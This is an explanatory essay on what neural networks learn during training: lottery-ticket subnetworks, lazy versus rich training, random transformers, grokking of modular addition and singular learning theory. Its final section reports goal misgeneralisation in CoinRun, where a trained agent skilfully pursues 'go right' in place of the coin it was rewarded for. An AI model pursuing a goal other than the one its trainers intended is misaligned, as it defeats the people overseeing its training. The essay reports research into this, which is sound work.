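1. Train a large network from random weights.
2. Delete the weights that ended up smallest, keeping perhaps the largest 10 per cent.
3. Return the surviving weights to the random values they started with.
4. Train this small network by itself.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) reports that the small networks reached about the same accuracy on new data as the original ones, in about as many training steps. Some learned faster and generalised better. Frankle and Carbin called the small networks "winning tickets" because a large network contains a huge number of subnetworks, and one of them is likely to have started, by chance, with a good combination of weights.

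The experiment suggests that the deleted weights, which the finished network didn't need, weren't needed to train it either.

In a popular, stronger version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the random network contains a subnetwork that is already decent at the task, and training strengthens it while weakening the others. John Wentworth, an AI-alignment researcher, describes this version in the forum post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Frankle and Carbin's experiment didn't show that this version is true. A winning ticket still needs training, and their procedure finds it only by training the large network first. One commenter on the post adds that the ticket's weights may end up with different values when it is trained alone than when it is trained as part of the large network.

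The same commenter points to follow-up work that found the original claim wrong for large networks. In those networks, researchers have to reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, rather than to their random starting values. The idea that a large network often contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task has held up.

### Subnetworks that need no training

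Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) left the random weights at their starting values and chose only which ones to delete. The list of deletions is called a mask. According to a commenter on Wentworth's post, masking alone produced a network that classified 65 per cent of the images correctly on CIFAR-10, a test with ten kinds of object.

Malach and colleagues (2020) then proved that a wide enough random network contains good subnetworks of this kind. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) traces how later proofs reduced the width required by using sums of subsets of random numbers to approximate the desired weights. Suppose five random values are available for one connection: 0.62, −0.35, 0.81, −0.14 and 0.27. Keeping 0.62 and −0.14 gives 0.48, close to a desired weight of 0.5, while keeping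 −0.35, −0.14 and 0.27 gives −0.22, close to −0.2. Five values have 32 subsets and twenty have over a million, so the error of the best subset shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider.

Otsuka and colleagues extended the proof to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers use attention, in which the match between one token's "query" and another's "key" sets how much information passes between them. The proof covers transformers without normalisation layers. In a small test, the error fell with the width n of the random network roughly as 0.8 × e^(−0.06n), so the error halved each time the width increased by about 12.

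The researchers also searched for good masks in versions of GPT-2 with random weights. When they made the starting query and key weights about 2.8 times larger, as their theory suggested, the masked networks came closer to the performance of trained ones. But the search used backpropagation on a large collection of Wikipedia articles, so it was a form of training.

These theorems hold for every target network of a suitable size. The same random network therefore contains a dog detector, a cat detector and a network that mislabels every dog, which differ only in which weights the mask keeps. Specifying a particular set of 100,000 weights out of a million takes about 469,000 bits. Many masks may work equally well, but finding one still requires training data. In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, a learner that needs so much outside information possesses little of the concept beforehand.

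A thought experiment in the discussion of Wentworth's post supports the same point. Suppose a network has several connections between every pair of neurons, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Deleting some of these connections can leave a combined weight of any whole number up to the original total, so a mask can produce a vast range of circuits. Yet it would be odd to say that the original network contained anything useful.

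### The missing dog detector

Wentworth argues that if training merely picked out an existing dog detector, some neuron would have to respond reliably to dogs before training. He finds this implausible because there are far more possible functions than neurons. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, or about 10³⁰⁸, and a photograph has far more than ten pixels. A network with a trillion neurons could contain only a tiny fraction of these functions. Even the functions that small circuits can compute are too numerous for the network to contain them all.

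The experiments on simplicity bias showed that random networks produce some functions more often than others, so counting functions isn't enough to determine whether the useful parts are already present. Wentworth accepts that dog detectors are more special than arbitrary functions, but thinks the number of equally special functions is still exponentially large. He also accepts that very small circuits, such as edge detectors, may be present before training.

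One commenter replied that the number of subnetworks also grows exponentially, so a random network may need to be only slightly larger than a circuit to contain it. The commenter also doubted that "present at the beginning" means "easily found by gradient descent". Wentworth answered that a subnetwork containing such a circuit detects dogs only after masking has disconnected it from the rest of the network. Before that, its neurons don't respond to dogs in particular, so the gradient doesn't favour them.

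A better objection in the same discussion was that the detector need not be a single neuron. If no neuron picks out dogs but a weighted sum of neurons does, gradient descent could easily find that sum. Wentworth agreed that his standard could be looser. He proposed that the real "tickets" are weighted sums of the slopes of the network's output with respect to each weight, and that training finds a sum that fits the data. This holds if training stays close to a linear approximation around the starting weights.

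### When features stay fixed

Suppose training changes the starting weights θ₀ by small amounts Δ. Then

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δ

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output for x would change with each weight. The architecture and the random weights fix these slopes for every input before training begins. Training only determines Δ, how much of each slope to add. The network may still be a complicated function of x, but training it is now a linear regression on fixed features.

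The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, records how training on one input affects another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

If a small step on input x′ raises the output there by some amount, it raises the output for x by about K(x, x′)/K(x′, x′) times as much. In the earlier toy network f(x) = a·x + b·x², the slopes are x and x², so K(1, 1) is 2 and K(2, 1) is 6. Raising the output for 1 by 0.1 therefore raises the output for 2 by 0.3, which is why it went from 1.8 to 2.1. The ratio is exact here because the output is linear in a and b.

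The linear approximation fails for the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, starting from w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2. For an input of 1, the approximation is 0.1 + 0.2Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂. Gradient descent on this formula reaches the target of 1 by adding 0.62 to w₁ and 1.55 to w₂. With those changes, the real network would output 1.12 × 1.75, or about 1.96, because the formula leaves out the product Δ₁Δ₂, which is about 0.96. In ordinary training, K(1, 1) = w₁² + w₂² rises from 0.29 to about 2, so the slopes don't stay fixed.

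If the same network starts from w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.01, its output is again 0.1. Under the approximation, reaching the target now means adding 0.00009 to w₁ and 0.09 to w₂, and these changes bring the real output within 0.00001 of the target. Training has hardly changed the internal feature, w₁·x, but has raised its weight in the output, w₂, from 0.01 to 0.1.

Researchers call training lazy when the internal features barely change from their random starting values and the linear approximation holds, and rich when the features change substantially to fit the task.

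### What makes training lazy or rich

If a large constant multiplies a network's output, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved even though the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, they grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons.

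**Size of the starting weights.** Large starting weights favour lazy training, while small ones favour rich training because they have to grow. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks with very small starting weights. At first, every neuron contributes almost nothing to the output. Each one turns towards a direction that would help reduce the remaining error, while its size changes much more slowly. When one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output, the loss drops sharply and the others turn towards reducing the error that is left.

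Whether training is lazy or rich also depends on the network's parametrisation, meaning how its weights and output scale with its width. Suppose a two-layer linear network adds up the contributions of N neurons, its weights start with a typical size of 1 and random signs, and its output has to change by 1. If the network divides the sum by √N, each weight needs to change by about 0.5/√N, which is 0.005 for 10,000 neurons, so training becomes lazy as the width grows. If it divides the sum by N, each weight needs to change by about 0.5 at any width, so training stays rich.

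Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to a material under force. A small force deforms the material slightly without changing its internal structure, but a large force rearranges it.

### How much of the representation is new?

For a simple case, we can calculate how much of a trained network's representation was there at the start. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, solved the training of a very wide two-layer linear network exactly. They split the variation in its internal activity along each input direction into a part present at the start and a part formed by learning. If the weights in both layers start with a variance of 1, their formula gives

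learned part / initial part = √(1 + γ²θ²) − 1

at the end of training. Here θ measures how strongly the desired output depends on that direction, and a larger γ shrinks the network's output, which makes training richer.

| | Strong direction (θ = 1) | Weak direction (θ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy training (γ = 0.1) | 0.005 | 0.0000005 |
| Rich training (γ = 10) | 9.05 | 0.005 |

In the lazy case, almost all of the representation comes from the random start. Rich training makes the learned part nine times as large as the initial one along the strong direction, but leaves the weak direction almost unchanged. So a richly trained network still keeps some of its random features, mainly where changing them would help little with the task. Nakamuta and Teramae saw similar changes in networks with non-linear functions.

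A difference in features can affect how a network handles new inputs. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained small networks on a continuous version of "exactly one input is on". The inputs were two angles, each given as a cosine and a sine. An angle counted as "on" in one half of the circle and "off" in the other. The researchers left one region of angle pairs out of training, then tested the networks on it.

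Networks that started with small weights learned richly and gave the right answers in the missing region, while those that started with large weights learned lazily and failed there. In the version where "on" means between 0 and 180 degrees, only the sine matters, and the rich networks had learned to ignore the cosines. Because 60 and 120 degrees have the same sine, a network that uses only the sine will treat them alike, even if it was trained on only one of them. The lazy networks kept a random mixture of all four input numbers, so nothing made them treat the two angles alike.

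This task is very small and favors networks that ignore half the inputs. Lazy networks can do well on other tasks. One commenter on Wentworth's post wrote that networks restricted to the linear approximation generally do worse than the originals, "but not by a lot", and added that researchers have usually tested them on fairly easy problems. Simon and colleagues report that theories based on the approximation often overestimate how many examples a real network needs, because they leave out the network's ability to learn features.

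### Transformers with random insides

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested how much a transformer can do if its inner layers stay random. They trained only the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token and position) and the final layer, which turns the network's activity into predictions. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs for transformers with two inner layers. "Width" is the number of values that represent each token inside the network.

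| Task | Random inside, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random inside, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of a sum divided by 199 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

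The wide random layers could therefore carry out all four tasks, given a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs. But the encoding mattered a great deal. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the final layer, accuracy on new remainder problems was 0.4 per cent, so training that layer alone wasn't enough to extract the useful computation from the random network.

On the remainder task, ten directions of activity accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in the first layer, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3 per cent, so the activity wasn't concentrated in a small group of neurons. Zhong and Andreas call this "subspace selection", because the trained embeddings confine the activity to a few directions in which the random layers happen to do something useful. Unlike the search for a lottery ticket, this method deletes no connections.

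Random transformers did badly when the task needed many directions at once. On a test of memorising 262,144 random associations, a random transformer of width 128 got 4.5 per cent right, against 80.5 per cent for a fully trained one. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trainable weights had a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model with 0.7 million weights. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random model's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

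In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) left a smaller part of the network random. One version kept the query and key weights at their starting values but trained everything else. Another replaced attention with a fixed random pattern that didn't depend on the text.

| | Fully trained | Random queries and keys | Fixed random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
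| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Loss on Wikipedia articles | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on educational web pages | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The version with random queries and keys still developed "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. These heads need not have existed before training, because training changed the activations that entered the fixed query and key weights, so the attention patterns could change too. The version with a fixed attention pattern couldn't adapt this way and mostly failed to find the paired values.

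These experiments show that some random parts are good enough to build on, but not that normal training uses them in the same way. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether the mechanisms they found gradually develop into those of a fully trained transformer or full training develops its mechanisms differently.

### Which regime describes current practice?

Lazy training selects from what was already there, in the sense that the random initialization fixes all the features and training only changes how the network combines them. But training combines a huge number of features, whereas an antigen in Jerne's theory selects antibodies that already fit.

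Training a modern network from scratch is better described as rich than lazy. Simon and colleagues argue that the lazy limit is the wrong limit to study, because the network's internal activity for a given input never changes during training. They favour the "maximal update parametrisation", a set of scaling rules that keeps features changing even in very wide and deep networks. Even in rich training, the initial random weights affect which features develop first and which solution the network reaches.

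Fine-tuning a language model may be different. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that it happens close to the linear regime, so the model's existing features might change little. But those features come from pre-training, not random weights.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a pre-trained language model, with six frozen random layers of the same width. One task uses Rule 90, in which each cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. With the random layers, the training loss stayed at the level of random guessing for 50,000 steps. The final error was 0.47 in one run and 0.49 in another, compared with an average of 0.25 with the pre-trained layers.

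## What forms inside a network during training?

In the best-understood case, training built a method that nobody had described in the data. A small transformer learned to add numbers by treating them as positions on a circle. It first memorised its training examples, and only much later came to rely on the circle method, which also worked on new examples.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which totals wrap around at some limit p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2. They used p = 113, which allows 12,769 pairs of numbers, and trained the network on 30 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy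 on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and Power and colleagues had discovered it in 2022.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's weights. It gives each number n the angle 360° × k × n / p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in order. With k = 2, they go around twice, so neighbouring numbers sit twice as far apart. To add a and b, the network takes these steps:

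1. The embedding turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. Call the two angles A and B.
2. The attention and middle layers combine these values using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. For each possible answer c, with angle C, the output layer computes cos(A + B − C). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
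4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results.

Take 5 + 4 with p = 7, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°, the angle of 2. The scores for all seven answers are:

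| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

At the right answer all the cosines equal 1, and everywhere else they partly cancel. With p = 113, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from its neighbours on the circle, which would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five were weighted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

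### Testing the explanation

Some of the evidence for this method consists only of patterns in the trained network. The embedding had a substantial component at only six frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a single frequency. Patterns like these could exist without the network depending on them, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the trained network and measured the loss.

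| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the 10 directions of neuron activity that the method needs | 0.00000012 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the output | 0.00000007 |
| Remove those 10 directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network's loss was higher than 4.73, the loss it would get by giving every answer an equal probability. When the researchers kept only what the method needs, the network did better than it had originally. Together, these results are unusually complete causal evidence that the network uses this method.

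The network also passes the tests for having a concept in the richer sense, because it represents numbers as positions on circles, uses the same representation for every pair, and fails without that representation.

### Before the jump

The network changes gradually, even though its accuracy on new pairs rises suddenly. Once they knew the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues tested copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured how well each copy did with only those frequencies in its output, and how well it did on its training pairs with those frequencies removed.

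For the first 1,400 passes, removing the key frequencies made little difference, because the network was memorising. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more damage because the circular method was already forming, even though the loss on the training pairs and the new pairs stayed flat. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that leftovers of the memorised solution act as noise at this point and hold back the general one. The loss on new pairs dropped only when these leftovers disappeared, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

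These measurements depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### Competing circles

A different random start leads to different frequencies. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied what determines which frequencies a network keeps, using ordinary layered networks instead of transformers. Before training, each number's embedding is a random list of values, and any such list is a mixture of all the possible frequencies. Every candidate circle is therefore present at first, at roughly similar strength. By the end of training, three to five circles usually remain and the rest have shrunk to almost nothing.

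The researchers trained the network many times from the same random embedding, with different random weights in the other layers each time, and counted how often each circle survived. Across ten embeddings, the correlation between a circle's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. They then edited the embeddings before training. When they made one frequency much stronger than the others, it survived almost every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. So initial strength helps to cause survival, but doesn't fully determine it. When the researchers left only two frequencies with substantial strength, training sometimes revived one of the others from almost nothing.

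How fast a circle grows in the first few steps also helps predict whether it survives. A simple classifier using both initial strength and early growth could tell surviving circles from dying ones 83.8 per cent of the time.

The circles also depend on each other. Ding and colleagues removed all but a few and found that the network could not do the task with one circle, still had a high loss with two, and had a loss close to zero with three. Larger embeddings ended up with more circles. Without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise.

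This resembles Jerne's theory of antibodies more closely than most training does, because the candidates already exist and training selects some of them. But a faint circle in a random embedding is a very small part of the finished method, since the later layers still have to learn to combine the angles and read off the answer. Any random list of numbers contains every frequency, so a faint circle in a random embedding is not evidence that the embedding encodes anything about addition.

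Ding and colleagues also froze the random embedding and trained only the other layers, with p = 59. The loss on new pairs improved sharply once each number had more than 59 values in its embedding. To extract a perfect circle, the next layer needs one weighted sum of those values that gives the right cosine for each of the 59 numbers, and another that gives the right sines. Each sum must satisfy 59 equations, which generally requires at least 59 adjustable weights when the embedding is random. Training can extract a circle from a large enough random embedding, but it could also extract any other arrangement of the 59 numbers.

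The circuit that forms depends on the network and how it is trained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which some simple networks used every available frequency, while transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings also changed the mechanism. The paper proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies all these mechanisms.

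### Why memorising gives way

The memorised solution already gets every training pair right, so the training examples alone do little to move the network away from it. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, weight decay drove the change. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and it didn't happen without weight decay or a similar penalty on complexity.

Weight decay pushes a network towards whichever solution produces the right answers with smaller weights. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising each pair requires 0.5 units of squared weight and that the circular method requires 1,000 units however many pairs there are. Memorising 3,800 training pairs would then require 1,900 units, more than the circular method, while memorising 1,000 pairs would require only 500. Consistent with this, Varma and others found that a network that had already grokked went back to memorising when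 they continued training it on a smaller dataset.

This explains why a network would keep the circular method after learning it, but not how gradient descent finds it. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how that happens in networks with one hidden layer.

At first, in a stage called lazy training, the hidden neurons respond to their inputs at random, and the output layer learns to fit the training pairs using those responses. A perfect fit would leave no error to pass back to the hidden neurons, but weight decay prevents one, so a small error remains that carries information about the right answers.

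Each hidden neuron then changes almost independently of the others, in the direction that increases a quantity Tian calls its energy:

E = ½ × the sum, over all answers c, of (the neuron's total activity on pairs with answer c)²

Activity here is relative to the neuron's average. A neuron has high energy if it responds the same way to pairs that share an answer. Suppose p = 3, so there are nine pairs, three for each answer. A neuron that is active on only one pair has an energy of 1/3. If it spreads the same total squared activity evenly over all three pairs that add up to 0, its energy is 1.

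A real neuron can't respond that selectively, because it applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Tian proves that if neurons square this sum, p is odd, and all the pairs are available for training, then at the peaks of the energy each neuron is tuned to a single frequency. The circles therefore follow from the structure of the task, while the random start determines which peak each neuron reaches.

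Later, the neurons begin to affect each other. Similar ones push each other apart, and the remaining error steers the rest towards frequencies that are still missing. Under somewhat idealised assumptions, 2p − 2 hidden neurons are enough to solve the whole task this way. For p = 113, that is 224 neurons, whereas a network with one neuron for each pair would need 12,769.

The same peaks remain when the network trains on only some of the pairs, as long as the number of training pairs grows at least in proportion to p × log p. The total number of pairs grows as p², so larger values of p need a smaller fraction of them, and Tian's experiments are consistent with this. With too few examples, or very one-sided ones, the peaks can change into neurons that memorise. Near the boundary, both kinds can exist. In one experiment with p = 127 and a fifth of the pairs, small learning rates led to neurons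 that generalised, while a larger rate led to memorising neurons with much higher energy. So the features that gradient descent finds depend on the size of its steps as well as on how well the features score.

Tian's proofs cover mainly small networks and tasks like addition, and his extension to deeper networks is only a sketch. He also confirmed another researcher's report that a large initial learning rate can produce grokking without weight decay, which he attributes to the stronger early signal that the hidden neurons receive.

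### Fit and complexity

Singular learning theory assigns each solution a number λ, the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set. Near a solution, the weight settings with loss at most ε above the minimum form a region whose volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. For a single weight w with loss w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is the sum of ten such squares, one for each weight, λ is 5, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the region ten billion times smaller. Weights that don't affect the output add nothing to λ. A low λ therefore means that many nearby settings work about equally well. The region's volume is a local version of the volume in the volume hypothesis.

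The theory is Bayesian, which means that it describes how probability spreads over weight settings in the light of the data. A region around a solution gets more probability the lower its free energy, which for n examples is approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0 and a λ of 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples, the free energies are 345 for A and 148 for B, so the simpler solution B is favoured despite its worse fit. With 100,000 examples, they are 576 and 1,230, so A is favoured. In grokking, both the memorised solution and the general one fit the training data almost perfectly, so the comparison depends mostly on λ.

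Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimated λ throughout training for networks with 1,024 hidden neurons and p = 53. Averaged over 100 runs, λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new pairs rose sharply, although the estimate used only the training pairs. λ kept falling after accuracy levelled off, while a standard measure of the loss's curvature began to rise again, so λ isn't just another measure of flatness.

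These curves fit the idea that training moves from a complex solution to a simpler one, but they don't show that the lower λ caused the move. Cullen and colleagues stress that the theory predicts which solution is more probable given the data, but not when gradient descent will move from one to the other.

Their formulas don't predict the fall either. For this network, they give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,000 for the memorised solution and about 81,000 for the final one. The two are hard to compare, because the first formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output layer. Cullen and colleagues call the second a reference value that could be too high if the trained network effectively uses fewer neurons. The network would have to use fewer than about 344 of its 1,024 neurons for that estimate to drop below 27,000. But in their experiments, the final λ rose steadily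 with the number of neurons, which they take as a sign that a wide network isn't just a small one with idle neurons added.

### From edges to dog heads

Researchers have also found features built from simpler ones in larger networks. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) describes a 2020 study by Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The researchers looked for the images that most activated each neuron and traced the connections between neurons. The early layers detected edges, textures and changes of colour. Later layers detected curves and corners, and then parts of objects such as eyes and wheels. A neuron that responded to dog heads had strong connections from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The car detector drew on detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies in the right arrangement.

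The network also reused the same edge detectors to detect wheels, faces and buildings. This suggests how training can produce Wentworth's missing dog detector, since it only has to combine parts also used for other categories.

The images that activate a neuron are correlational evidence of what it detects. Tracing the weights gives better evidence because it shows which other neurons can influence that neuron and how, but it doesn't measure how much the network's answers depend on the neuron.

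Most evidence about when features form during training is correlational. Nanda and colleagues cite a study which found that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, picked up many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and rediscovered human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. Cullen and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which changes in λ coincided with new linguistic abilities in small language models. The researchers also used the curves of λ over training to identify when certain circuits began to form. If a circuit and an ability appear at the same time, the circuit may produce the ability, but something else in training could be responsible for both.

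### Features in random networks

In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features that are spread over many neurons. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers then examine the texts that activate each feature and try to describe what those texts share, often using another language model.

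In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found features that looked about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a feature that responds to the word "dog" can exist before any training.

The fact that a feature has a sensible description is therefore weak evidence that training created it. For stronger evidence, the same method has to find something in the trained network that it doesn't find in a random one. Interventions can also provide evidence. Removing ten directions from the addition network destroyed its nearly perfect ability to add, which a random network doesn't have.

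*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that draw almost the same picture but have very different internal structures. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The others were trained with SGD to copy the finished pictures. The Picbreeder networks tended to be orderly. For example, changing a single weight in the network that drew a skull could open the skull's mouth. Similar changes to the SGD networks distorted the picture haphazardly. The paper calls the SGD networks' representations "fractured", because information that belongs together is split up, and "entangled", because things that should be independent are mixed together.

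Like the toy networks A and B, these pairs show that correct outputs don't guarantee well-organised concepts. It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. A separate control for the mouth doesn't help a network that only has to copy one skull, but shared edge detectors do help one that has to recognise a thousand categories. A network that has to add pairs of numbers it hasn't seen needs a method that works for all of them.

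### Does gradient descent write programs?

Furman combines evidence of this kind into the general hypothesis that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. He says many researchers already hold this view informally. He uses "program" to mean a solution made of simple operations, each with only a few inputs, whose results feed into further operations. The theoretical ideal for such a search is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. No computer can carry this out in full, and even approximations take exponentially long.

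The hypothesis differs from the idea that training selects a function. In the addition task, a lookup table of all 12,769 answers would compute the same function as the circular method but would be a different program. Furman argues that this difference affects gradient descent, which uses only the network's current weights. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function have the same loss, but their gradients can point in different directions, as they did when the two-weight network's starting weights were swapped.

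This is also why he describes networks as constructing programs instead of enumerating them. There are far too many candidate programs to try one by one, whereas each step of gradient descent uses only local information to modify the current program. He speculates that simple programs may be steps toward more complex ones, which would let training build a solution in stages. The addition network is consistent with this, since its circular method grew for thousands of passes before its accuracy on new pairs improved.

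A commenter with a doctorate in program synthesis objected to the name because "synthesis" doesn't rule out enumeration. Going through programs one by one is a standard technique in that field. Another commenter, Artemy, pointed out that a neural network is already a program and every setting of its weights has the same length. On this view, "finding short programs" should be "finding simple functions". Furman replied that the relevant program is the one the network effectively runs. A network with many dead neurons behaves like a smaller network, although its list of weights is just as long.

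He admits nobody has defined this effective program precisely. Weights can change smoothly from running one program to running another, with no clear point where the first ends and the second begins. He hopes singular learning theory can help, because it deals with directions in which weights can change without affecting the output.

The hypothesis also has to explain why most networks look so messy. Furman answers that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. Someone who probed a games console's transistors would also see a mess, although the console runs programs. For example, earlier studies found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all the frequencies at once, with no visible order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a different analysis reveals a simple method, which turns multiplication into addition. In arithmetic modulo 7, where totals wrap around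 after 6, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, the method adds the exponents 2 and 3 and gets 3⁵, which is 5. The network places numbers on circles according to their exponents.

Researchers eventually found the order in that case. When they haven't found any, it is very hard to test the claim that a messy network contains an unreadable program.

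Gradient descent also fails to find some short programs. Suppose the right answer is 1 if an odd number of k inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. The rule is short, but knowing all but one of the relevant inputs doesn't help you predict the answer, so a partly built solution may not reduce the loss. One commenter recalled an experiment in which each input was a simple judgement about an image. Training on the final answer alone stopped working at about four images. When the network was also given the right answer for each image, it could handle up to about twenty. This fits Valiant's suggestion about teaching complicated concepts in stages.

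## Does the network learn the concept its trainer had in mind?

Often it does, but training can't guarantee it, because the training data usually fit more than one rule, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. If two rules give the same output on every training example, they have the same loss or earn the same reward. Which one the network learns then depends on its inductive bias, such as a tendency to learn simple functions. The trainer may not find out which rule it learned until the network receives a new input on which the rules give different outputs.

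### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

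The agent became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, it still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent acts skilfully on new inputs, but as if it had a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded.

At least three rules fit the training levels: go to the coin, go right, and go to the wall. To separate "go right" from "go to the wall", the researchers let the character pass through the end wall. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time. But PPO's critic predicted the most reward when the character was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The agent and the critic shared the layers that process the image and were trained on the same levels and rewards, yet they learned different rules, neither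 of which was the one the trainers intended.

A raw success rate can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In a separate rerun, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small lead may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

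Failures became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and rarer still when they did so in more. If running right collects a randomly placed coin about 55 per cent of the time, then "go right" and "go to the coin" differ in only about 900 of the 100,000 levels. An agent that follows "go right" therefore loses an average of 0.02 × 0.45 × 10, or 0.09, points per level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

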